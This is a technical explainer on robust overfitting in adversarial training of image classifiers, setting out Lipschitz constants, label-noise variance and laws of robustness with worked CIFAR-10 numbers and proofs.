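# Lipschitz constants, label noise and robust overfitting in adversarial training

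## What robust overfitting, Lipschitz constants and label variance are

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Neural networks that recognise images are very prone to such errors. The main practical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on inputs changed to raise its loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. This helps, but late in training the network often keeps getting better at withstanding attacks on its training images while getting worse at withstanding them on new images. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

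Robust overfitting has several competing explanations. The one considered here starts from label noise. Some training labels are wrong, or could reasonably have been different, and a network with enough parameters can fit them anyway. To do so, its output has to change a lot over short distances in input space, which an attacker can exploit. Whether this argument holds depends on the exact meanings of "fit", "a lot" and "short", so the definitions come first.

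### The min-max objective and how to attack a model

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that later work has kept. Take n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) whose inputs have d dimensions, and a model f with p parameters, written together as θ. The developer looks for

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ),

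where ℓ is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation allowed. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. The budget means nothing until someone names a norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each coordinate separately, so the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for small colour images lets every colour value of every pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. In the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

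Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss (for ℓ∞, along the sign of the gradient), projects the result back into the allowed region if it has left it, and repeats, typically ten times. The developer then updates θ on the perturbed inputs as on ordinary data. To check whether PGD misses much stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated bad point that gradient steps never reach.

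A model's robust error is its error rate on attacked inputs, and its robust accuracy is one minus that rate. Both depend on the attack, and a weak attack overstates robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD can fail because its step size is fixed or because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a model is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD with different losses, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack measures the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly under all four. Another attack might succeed where these fail, so the figure is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy.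 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, for 13 models by more than 10%. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

### How robust overfitting came to light

By 2020, networks were commonly trained for as long as practical. Ordinary test error usually keeps falling, or at worst levels off, even after a network has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this does not hold for adversarial training.

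They used the image datasets SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and the much larger ImageNet. On the two CIFAR sets they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. On CIFAR-10, robust test error dipped just after the first cut and then climbed for the rest of the run, while robust training error kept falling. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks. "Lowest" is the best value at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

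| Dataset | Budget ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row deserves less weight than the others because Rice and colleagues got it by continuing to train a model that another group had released, and the final error swung by about nine points from epoch to epoch. For ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, robust error rose less, by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100. Error on clean CIFAR-10 images fell slightly in the ℓ∞ run, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

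Replacing the sudden cut in the learning rate with smoother schedules did not prevent robust overfitting. The error curves were smoother but still turned upward, and on SVHN the rise began before any cut. Wider networks had lower robust error, both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained. Penalties on the size of the weights and heavier data augmentation helped somewhat. None of these methods left the model better off at the end of training than early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on data held out from training. With 1,000 held-out images and a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network), early stopping on CIFAR-10 gave 46.9% robust test error. The best checkpoint that Rice and colleagues could find using the test set itself had 46.7%, only 0.2 percentage points lower.

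TRADES, a more elaborate training method that had counted as a clear advance, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD training reached 43.2% when stopped at the right moment, and the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence. Much of the field's apparent progress was due to when people stopped training. Early stopping avoids the late phase of training but does not explain why that phase does harm.

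Robust overfitting still occurs in recent experiments. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain PGD for 120 epochs and evaluated it with AutoAttack. Between the best checkpoint and the last, robust accuracy fell from 46.33% to 41.36% on CIFAR-10, from 23.85% to 19.55% on CIFAR-100 and from 43.02% to 38.66% on SVHN. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, makes faster early progress but shows the same late decline in several runs, and it recommends stopping early. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that the decline on CIFAR-10 was mild at a perturbation budget of ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets up to 8/255.

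Some modified training methods reduce robust overfitting. Liu, Yang and their co-authors blend each epoch's parameters with those of earlier epochs and add a term to the loss, which cuts the drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.83 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a reformulated objective under which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not decline. Robust overfitting is therefore the default behaviour of plain adversarial training, and any explanation of it should allow for cases where it does not occur.

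Robust overfitting has other candidate causes besides label noise. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the network abandoning, late in training, features that several classes share, such as the wheels common to cars and trucks. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute it to training images that a given architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. They argue that corrupted data is not the reason, because larger networks have fewer such images. Unlike these accounts, the label-noise account comes with theorems, which concern the slope of the trained function.

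### Lipschitz constants and margins

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs:

L = sup over x ≠ x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness training methods, uses this definition for networks with several outputs, with a norm in place of the absolute value. L is global, so the steepest spot anywhere in input space sets it for the whole function, even if no real image lies near that spot. The local Lipschitz constant at x, written L(x, r), takes the same supremum over only those pairs of inputs within distance r of x. It never exceeds L and may be far smaller.

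Slope matters for robustness because of the margin. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of f(x). The margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right, and its size |f(x)| is the distance from the output to the point where the prediction flips. A perturbation δ moves the output by at most L‖δ‖. The sign therefore cannot change as long as

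‖δ‖ < |f(x)| / L.

If f(x) = 0.8 and L = 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the prediction. With a local constant, the safe radius is the smaller of r and |f(x)| / L(x, r), since the local bound applies only within distance r of x. When a classifier picks the largest of several class scores, the margin is the gap between the top two scores. Both scores can change, so if each has Lipschitz constant L, the safe radius is half the gap divided by L.

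The norm in the definition of L has to match the norm of the attack, or one has to be converted to the other. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε has Euclidean (ℓ2) length ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits ℓ2 lengths up to about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used. A reader who overlooks this factor can misjudge what a theorem about L in the ℓ2 norm implies for an ℓ∞ attack.

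A small L together with a decent margin proves that the model is safe within some radius, but a large L does not prove that an attack exists, because the steep region may lie far from the data, or the output may change steeply without crossing zero. L also depends on scale, since multiplying f by ten multiplies L by ten but leaves every prediction and every safe radius unchanged. Requiring the model to output values close to +1 and −1 removes this scaling problem, because the labels then fix the scale, but the other two problems remain. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on L for adversarially trained models and treats a larger L as a sign of greater vulnerability. That reading is sensible, but it does not prove that robust test error must rise.

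### Label variance and the noise level

The other ingredient is a measure of how uncertain the labels are. The conditional label variance σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known:

σ² = E[ Var(y | x) ].

It matters because no predictor can beat it. For any function f chosen without sight of the fresh example (x, y), the expected squared error splits into two parts,

E[(f(x) − y)²] = σ² + E[(f(x) − E[y | x])²],

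and the second part is never negative. The best possible predictor outputs the average label E[y | x], which makes the second part zero and leaves an error of σ². This is the noise level.

Suppose each label is +1 or −1 and is flipped from the correct class with probability 0.1. For an input whose correct class is +1, the average label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which equals 4 × 0.1 × 0.9. The best predictor under squared error outputs 0.8. Its error is 0.04 with probability 0.9 and 3.24 with probability 0.1, which averages to 0.36. A predictor that always outputs +1 does slightly worse, averaging 0.40, because its error is 4 whenever the label is flipped.

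So if a model's training squared error on such data is below 0.36, it is fitting noise. It must have matched some of the flips in the training set, and new data will have different flips. This threshold is slightly inexact because of sampling variation. On 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the best predictor's own training error would typically be within about 0.004 of 0.36, so chance could easily explain an error of 0.358 but not one of 0.10.

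In adversarial training, the relevant error is the adversarial training loss C, the mean squared error on the perturbed training examples. The attacker can always leave an example unchanged, so C is at least as large as the error on the clean training examples. If C is below the noise level σ², the clean training error is too. The theorems use the gap τ = σ² − C to measure how far C is below σ². In the coin-flip example, C = 0.10 gives τ = 0.26.

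Most real networks minimise cross-entropy, whose floor under the same 10% flips is about 0.33 (in natural-log units), so the 0.36 figure doesn't apply to them. The σ² of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is also unknown, because their labels weren't flipped at a known rate, although Liu, Huang and their co-authors found ambiguous and even mislabelled images among the examples with the highest training loss.

Fitting a flipped label requires a steeper function. If two inputs at distance r carry the labels +1 and −1 and the model matches both exactly, its Lipschitz constant L is at least 2/r. When the inputs lie far apart, as images generally do, this bound is too small to matter. A law of robustness is a theorem that derives a stronger bound from all n examples together, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) connects such theorems to robust generalisation. How steep must a function be to fit n noisy labels with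 training error τ below the noise level, and how much steeper must it be to maintain that fit everywhere within ε of each training input?

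## Why fitting noisy labels requires a steep function or a large model

Two inputs that lie far apart can carry opposite labels without forcing a steep slope between them. A whole training set with noisy labels forces a good deal more, as Bubeck and Sellke showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples τ below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order

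τ √(nd / p),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels at all takes roughly n parameters. With only that many, L has to be of order τ√d, and a model whose L stays constant as d grows needs about nd parameters, d times as many. Bubeck and Sellke offered this as a partial explanation of why neural networks have far more parameters than training examples. For robust overfitting the interesting case is a network of fixed size. As training drives the loss further below the noise level, τ grows, and the floor under L rises with it.

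### The assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke assume n independent examples with labels between −1 and 1 and noise variance σ² > 0. They need the noise because without it, the true relation between inputs and labels could be a smooth, simple function, and a small model could match every label with a small Lipschitz constant L.

The model's p parameters must also come from a set of diameter W, and moving them by a distance r must change the output at any input by at most J·r. Neural networks with bounded weights and bounded inputs meet these conditions.

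The assumption that does most of the work is isoperimetry. A distribution of inputs satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded L-Lipschitz function f and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −d t² / (2cL²) ).

So the output of a smooth function on a random input is almost always close to its mean, and it gets closer as the number of dimensions grows. With c = 1, L = 1 and d = 3,072, the probability that the output differs from its mean by 0.1 or more is below one in two million. This holds for Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate and for uniform points on a sphere or a hypercube of diameter 1. In all these cases the scale of the inputs is about 1, which matters later for interpreting the bound in pixel units.

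Real images come in classes, and a function that outputs +1 on cats and −1 on trucks does not stay near its overall mean. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of k isoperimetric distributions, with k small relative to nτ², so that the function only has to stay near its mean within each component.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model in the class whose training error is at most σ² − τ satisfies

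L ≥ (τ/σ) · (1/√(Cc)) · √( nd / ( p log(1 + 60WJ/τ) + log(4/δ) ) ),

where this C is an unspecified absolute constant and not the adversarial training loss. The factor 1/σ strengthens the bound, since σ is at most 1, and it comes at the price of an extra condition that d be large compared with cL²σ²/τ². A model that fits every label exactly has τ = σ², and its L is then at least of order σ√(nd/p). The bound covers all models in the class at once, so the algorithm that found the model makes no difference.

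### The proof

In a simplified version of the argument, the labels are random coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model must match all of them exactly. Let f be an L-Lipschitz function chosen before seeing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f reaches that label at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n examples carry that label, so the probability that f matches them all is of order exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. With N candidate functions, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most N times as large. This probability stays tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd / log N).

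The full proof has to handle approximate fitting and a continuum of functions. Write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g(x) = E[y | x] is the best possible prediction and zᵢ is the noise. The training error of any f then splits into three parts:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² = (1/n) Σ zᵢ² + (2/n) Σ zᵢ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)) + (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))².

The first part is an average of n independent terms with mean σ², so it is almost certainly above σ² − τ/6. The third is never negative. If the total is nevertheless at most σ² − τ, the middle part has to be clearly negative. The true function g hardly correlates with the noise (its average product with zᵢ is almost certainly above −τ/6), so f has to do it:

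(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) zᵢ ≥ τ/4.

If a model's training error is below the noise level, its predictions must therefore correlate with the noise. The basic argument uses σ² only in this step, as the baseline from which τ is measured.

Now take one fixed f. Its outputs f(xᵢ) vary around their mean by only about L√(c/d), by isoperimetry. The noise zᵢ has mean zero at every input and is at most 2 in size, so the products of noise and deviation average out over n examples to something of order L√(c/(nd)). Bubeck and Sellke find that this average reaches τ/8 with probability at most

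2 exp( −τ² nd / (10⁴ c L²) ).

The mean of f times the average noise could contribute the remaining τ/8, but only if the average noise is unusually large, which is unlikely whatever f is. The factor d in the exponent comes entirely from isoperimetry. The factor 1/σ in the final bound comes from a refinement of this step. When the noise is small, the outputs of f have to vary more to reach the same total correlation with it.

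The last step extends the result from one function to every function in the class. Because there are infinitely many parameter settings, Bubeck and Sellke lay a grid over the parameter space, fine enough that every model has a grid model whose output is within τ/8 of its own on every input. Replacing a model with its neighbour on the grid changes the training error by at most τ/2, so if no grid model has a training error τ/2 below the noise level, no model has one τ below it. The grid needs at most (1 + 60WJ/τ)^p points. The logarithm of this bound, p log(1 + 60WJ/τ), replaces log N and introduces the parameter count p.

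The proof also uses the bound on the parameters at this step. Since W and J appear inside a logarithm, weights that grow polynomially with n and d weaken the result only slightly. The theorem would fail if the weights could be arbitrarily large, because a single real number with enough digits can encode many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, ranging up to 2 to the power 2^d, that matches at least three quarters of random labels with L of order d^(3/2) for n as large as 2^d/100. The network's unusual activation function makes it impractical, but the example shows that the theorem needs some limit on the weights.

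Depth affects the bound through J, which can grow exponentially with the number of layers D. The bound then weakens to order √(nd/(Dp)) for a fixed τ, although the dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays polynomial. The law still applies when a large network is compressed into a small one. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p, with only an extra factor of log p to account for the choice of which parameters are nonzero.

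For inputs on a sphere, the bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere lie more than 1 apart, so one can place a bump of radius 1 at each training input, with the height of its label, and add the bumps. The sum fits every label with n(d + 1) parameters, and its Lipschitz constant L does not grow with n or d. Projecting the inputs to p/n dimensions first gives matching constructions for smaller p.

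### The bound at the size of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The table sets all constants and logarithms to 1 and uses τ = 0.26, the value from the earlier example of 10% flipped labels and a training loss of 0.10.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) | τ√(nd/p) for τ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 39 | 10 |
| 1 million | 12 | 3.2 |
| 11 million (about a ResNet-18) | 3.7 | 0.97 |
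| 154 million | 1 | 0.26 |

The square root falls to 1 at 154 million parameters, and the bound including τ falls to 1 at about 10 million. For models larger than that, the bound no longer requires a Lipschitz constant above 1.

An L of 1 in these units is much lower than robustness requires. CIFAR-10 colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image typically lies about 14 from the average image in Euclidean distance. Dividing by 14 puts the images on the theorem's scale and shrinks the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits from 1.74 to about 0.125. A model with outputs of ±1 withstands this perturbation on every image if L is below 8. With τ = 0.26, the bound exceeds 8 only for models with fewer than about 160,000 parameters. Even on this generous reading, the theorem does not rule out a ResNet-18 that fits CIFAR-10 smoothly enough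 to be robust.

With its actual constants, the bound is uninformative at this size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the version without 1/σ as L ≥ τ/(2⁹√c) · √( nd / (p log(60WJ/τ) + log(4/δ)) ). For c = 1, WJ = 1 and τ = 0.26, a model would need fewer than ten parameters for this lower bound to reach 1. The same version requires nτ² to be at least 9⁴ log(8/δ), which for τ = 0.26 means more than 200,000 examples at any success probability. Constants like these are typical of proofs that chain several inequalities, and nobody tuned them. The theorem is useful for showing how the bound on L scales with n, d, p and τ.

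It is also unclear what d should be, because natural images fill only a small part of pixel space. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and they prove this for certain curved surfaces. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd at 10⁶ to 10⁷. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, but their prediction is at least closer to these results than the roughly 10⁴ parameters expected from counting equations.

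*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* predicted that good robust models for ImageNet need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, when robustly trained networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The prediction multiplies the number of images, n, by an effective dimension, d, in the thousands. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for d, which with 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed. However, it warns that tightly packed data behave as if they had more dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 has more than nd parameters if d is below about 220.

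Widening a network reduces the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant L, but Rice and colleagues found that the gap between best and final robust error persisted in wider networks. This finding limits how much of robust overfitting a shortage of parameters can explain.

### Inputs that do not satisfy isoperimetry

Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry, so it is worth asking what survives without it. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. They prove that an L-Lipschitz function then strays from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(8L²)), with no d in the exponent. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

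L ≥ (τ/32) · √( n / ( p ln(36WJ/τ) + ln(2/δ) ) ).

Without the factor √d, the bound is √(n/p), which on CIFAR-10 falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters, fewer than almost every image classifier has. According to Bubeck and Sellke, an intermediate assumption on the inputs (a Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of smooth functions) would give a bound of order n√d/p, which falls to 1 at about 2.8 million parameters. The threshold for CIFAR-10 therefore ranges from 50,000 to 154 million parameters, depending on what one assumes about the distribution of images.

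Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for robust fitting, and note that models with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 observation is better evidence than the conclusion, because a weaker lower bound under weaker assumptions does not establish how many parameters real images require.

Their other theorem drops the restriction on the model as well. It covers every function on the ball, with any number of parameters and weights of any size:

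L ≥ (n^(1/d) / K) · ( τ/8 − ½ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) ),

with K slightly above 96 at the size of CIFAR-10. The reason is geometric. In a bounded region of d dimensions, n points can keep a distance of about n^(−1/d) from one another and no more, so enough noisy points end up close together and the function between them has to be steep. In two or three dimensions this bites quickly. In 3,072 dimensions it does not, because 50,000^(1/3072) is 1.0035, and raising the factor to 2 would take about 10⁹²⁵ images. For τ = 0.26 and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 0.0003. Two training points in the unit ball with opposite labels, both fitted exactly, already force L to be at least 1.

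The bound rises with n, which Wu and colleagues call a "curse of big data". They suggest that practitioners with very large datasets might discard some data or pad the inputs with extra dimensions. Images already have so many dimensions that this wouldn't help in practice. Halving the CIFAR-10 training set, for example, would lower the bound's main factor by about 0.02%. The theorem matters for data with few dimensions, and it would matter for images if their effective dimension turned out to be very small.

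### Cross-entropy and other losses

Everything so far measures fit by squared error, while most classifiers minimise cross-entropy. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each starts from a strictly convex function φ. The loss of predicting b when the truth is a is the gap between φ at a and the tangent to φ drawn at b:

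D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − ⟨∇φ(b), a − b⟩.

Choosing φ(a) = ‖a‖² gives squared error. For a vector of class probabilities, choosing φ(a) = Σ aⱼ log aⱼ gives cross-entropy when the true label is a single class. Losses of this form are essentially the only ones for which the conditional mean E[y | x] is always the best prediction. The noise level, E[D(y, E[y | x])], therefore depends only on the data, not on the model class. It equals σ² for squared error and the conditional entropy H(y | x) for cross-entropy.

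In the earlier example of 10% flips, where the noise level in squared error is 0.36, the level in cross-entropy is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats.

The two numbers are close only because the labels are coded as ±1. With labels 0 and 1, the squared-error level would be 0.09.

A model's training loss can be below the noise level in squared error but above it in cross-entropy. Suppose a network matches 95% of the noisy training labels, so it has memorised about half of the flips, and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9999. If its probabilities are rescaled to outputs between −1 and 1, its squared error is about 0.20, well below the noise level of 0.36. Its cross-entropy is about 0.46, above the noise level of 0.325, because each of the remaining 5% of examples has a loss of 9.2 nats. The squared-error theorem still applies to this network, since it concerns the function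 and not the loss used in training. But anyone who reads τ off a training curve has to use the noise level for the plotted loss.

The proof by Das and colleagues has the same structure as the original. They split the loss into the noise level, a term that is never negative, and several terms that average to zero. Only one of these requires isoperimetry, and it measures how strongly the noise in the labels correlates with ∇φ(f(x)). For this to work, ∇φ must not change too fast over the range of the model's outputs. Cross-entropy violates that near probability zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity. Das and colleagues therefore cap the class scores (the outputs before the network turns them into probabilities) at ±M and assume that every class has a probability of at least α at every input. Up to constants and logarithms, a model that then fits τ below H(y | x) has

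L ≥ (τ/m) · √(nd/p),

where m is the number of classes and L is the Lipschitz constant of the class scores.

The condition on α seems unrealistic for clean photographs, since people would rarely label a truck as a frog. It holds when artificial noise spreads 10% of the labels evenly over the nine wrong classes, because every class then has a probability of at least 1.1%. The cap M matters more in practice because the number of examples that the theorem requires grows with M², although the cap affects the bound on L only through a logarithm. The required number of examples also grows with m³.

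### Classifiers with discontinuous outputs

A classifier that outputs only a class has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. The scores used to choose the class have a finite constant, but it changes when the scores are rescaled. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid both problems by measuring distance in input space. Their class stability S is the average distance from a random input to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. Unlike the Lipschitz constant L, S describes the typical input, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

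Their theorem covers a finite set of N two-class classifiers, on isoperimetric inputs and with some regularity of the decision regions. They let p = log N stand for the number of parameters and assume p ≥ n. The lowest true error rate in the set takes the role of the noise level. If a classifier's training error rate is τ below it, then with high probability S is at most of order

(1/τ) · √( p/(nd) ),

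or of order √(log(1/τ)/d) if that is larger. This is the law of Bubeck and Sellke turned upside down: small models that fit noise have decision boundaries close to the average input, and S can reach order 1 only with about nd parameters.

A classifier can have high stability in this sense and still be useless. The signed distance to the decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function, so isoperimetry applies to it. With c = 1 and d = 3,072, any classifier that assigns at least a tenth of inputs to each class has S below 0.1, however many parameters it has and whether or not it fits noise. On a single isoperimetric distribution, S can be of order 1 only if the classifier puts nearly all inputs into one class and assigns the other class only small regions around its training examples. This limit does not apply to data in separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends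 to mixtures, and it is for such data that the result is relevant to useful classifiers.

Infinite families require a stronger measure, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip the sign of a score near zero and so change the predicted class. This measure is the average absolute value of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. It does not change when the scores are rescaled, and it never exceeds S. It satisfies the same bound up to logarithmic factors.

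They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and networks with step-function activations on MNIST, all to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated the stability S by attacking each input with growing perturbations until the prediction changed. As width increased, stability and test accuracy rose and levelled off together, but the size of the weights did not track test accuracy in the same way. The networks with step functions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the result does not depend on the smooth scores assumed in the proof.

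These results match only the direction of the effect that the theory predicts. Von Berg and colleagues varied width but not label noise, so the runs do not show whether noise causes the instability. A failed attack also makes the boundary look further away than it is. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below what adversarially trained convolutional networks achieve on clean images.

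### From slope to test error

These laws give necessary conditions. Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but training may not find it. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof by Bombari and co-authors (2023) about two simplified models of neural networks. It shows that enough parameters yield smooth fits in the neural tangent kernel regime but not in the random features model.

A model can also have a small L without having learned anything. The sum of bumps on the sphere fits every training label with a constant L, but a fresh input is more than distance 1 from every training input, so the function outputs zero there. With ±1 labels, its test squared error is 1, the same as for a model that ignores the input, while the noise level is 0.36.

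A large L can likewise be harmless for most inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the noisy labels while its average squared slope over the input distribution is exponentially small. The steep parts can be so narrow that a random input almost never falls in them. Whether an attacker can reach them from a typical test image depends on their width and on ε, neither of which appears in the theorem. Das and colleagues list local Lipschitz constants and robust generalisation among the open problems. *Does Order Matter* studies robust generalisation by building on the n^(1/d) bound.

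Bubeck and Sellke conclude that if a developer stops training once the loss reaches the noise level, τ never exceeds 0 and the law requires neither a steep function nor a large model. They regard the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues on robust overfitting as confirmation. The experiments are consistent with this conclusion, but Rice and colleagues stopped where robust error on held-out images was lowest, and they did not know the noise level of CIFAR-10. A test would have to add label noise at a known rate and check whether robust error starts to rise when the training loss falls below the noise level.

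The theorems above concern the loss on clean training examples. They apply to an adversarially trained model with τ = σ² − C, but they don't account for how the model behaves around each example. Adversarial training requires the fit to hold everywhere within ε of each training input, which can raise the slope the model needs but not lower it.

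## The Lipschitz lower bound for adversarially trained models

A network that must keep each training label constant everywhere within ε of the image should need a steeper slope as ε grows. In their 2024 paper on hard training examples, Liu and colleagues tried to prove this by extending the law of robustness to adversarial training. They conclude that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L rises with the label variance σ² and the budget ε, and as the adversarial training loss C falls. Their theorem supports the claims about σ² and C but barely supports the claim about ε, which can be supported by a simpler argument.

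### The theorem

In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, let f be a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. An attacker who perturbs a training input xᵢ within the budget can reach a range of outputs. Let hᵢ be the largest number such that this range contains the interval from f(xᵢ) − hᵢ to f(xᵢ) + hᵢ. If the clean output is 0.7 and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, then hᵢ = 0.2, because the output can rise by only 0.2. The attacker can therefore move the output by at least hᵢ in the harmful direction, whichever label the example has.

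The theorem uses the smallest such number over all examples and all sufficiently well-trained models in the class:

h(C, ε) = min over models with adversarial training loss at most C of min over i of hᵢ.

With C fixed, h never decreases as ε grows. It also never decreases as C shrinks with ε fixed, because the minimum is then taken over fewer models.

The other assumptions are close to those of Bubeck and Sellke, with c, W and J in the same roles, except that all n training examples come from a single isoperimetric distribution. Suppose the trained model has adversarial training loss C, and define

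γ = σ² + h²(C, ε) − C.

Theorem 7 of Liu and colleagues states that if γ is not negative, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L ≥ (γ/2⁷) · √( nd / ( c · [ p log(4WJ/γ) − log( δ/2 − 2 exp(−nγ²/2¹¹) ) ] ) ).

This is the law of robustness with γ in place of τ = σ² − C, so the new term is h². It lacks the factor 1/σ from the sharper version of the law. The second logarithm is defined only if its argument is positive, which sets a minimum number of training examples.

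Liu and colleagues use the theorem to explain robust overfitting. Early in training, C is large, γ is negative and the theorem gives no bound. Once C falls below σ² + h², the bound applies, and it rises as the training loss falls further. They treat a larger L as a sign of greater vulnerability on test data, so robust test error should rise in the same phase. The explanation also covers the absence of robust overfitting when ε is so large that training fails and produces a constant classifier. In that case C stays high and the theorem does not apply, and robust test error is high but does not climb late in training.

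### The derivation

Take an example with label +1. The worst perturbation x′ lowers the output by at least h, and the perturbed error is

1 − f(x′) = (1 − f(x)) + (f(x) − f(x′)).

Neither part is negative, so the square of the sum is at least the sum of the squares:

(1 − f(x′))² ≥ (1 − f(x))² + h².

The same holds for label −1 with the signs reversed. Averaging over the training set, the clean training loss is at most C − h² = σ² − γ. The model therefore fits the clean examples to at least γ below the noise level, and the law of robustness gives the Lipschitz lower bound. The proof uses adversarial training only to bound the clean training loss.

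The inequality is loose. In the example with a clean output of 0.7, the clean squared error of 0.09 and h² of 0.04 sum to 0.13, while the squared error at the worst output of 0.4 is 0.36.

Anyone who has the trained network can measure its clean training loss and use that in the law of robustness, without needing h. The clean loss is at most C − h², so this gives a lower bound at least as large as Theorem 7's. The theorem is useful only when C is known and the clean loss is not.

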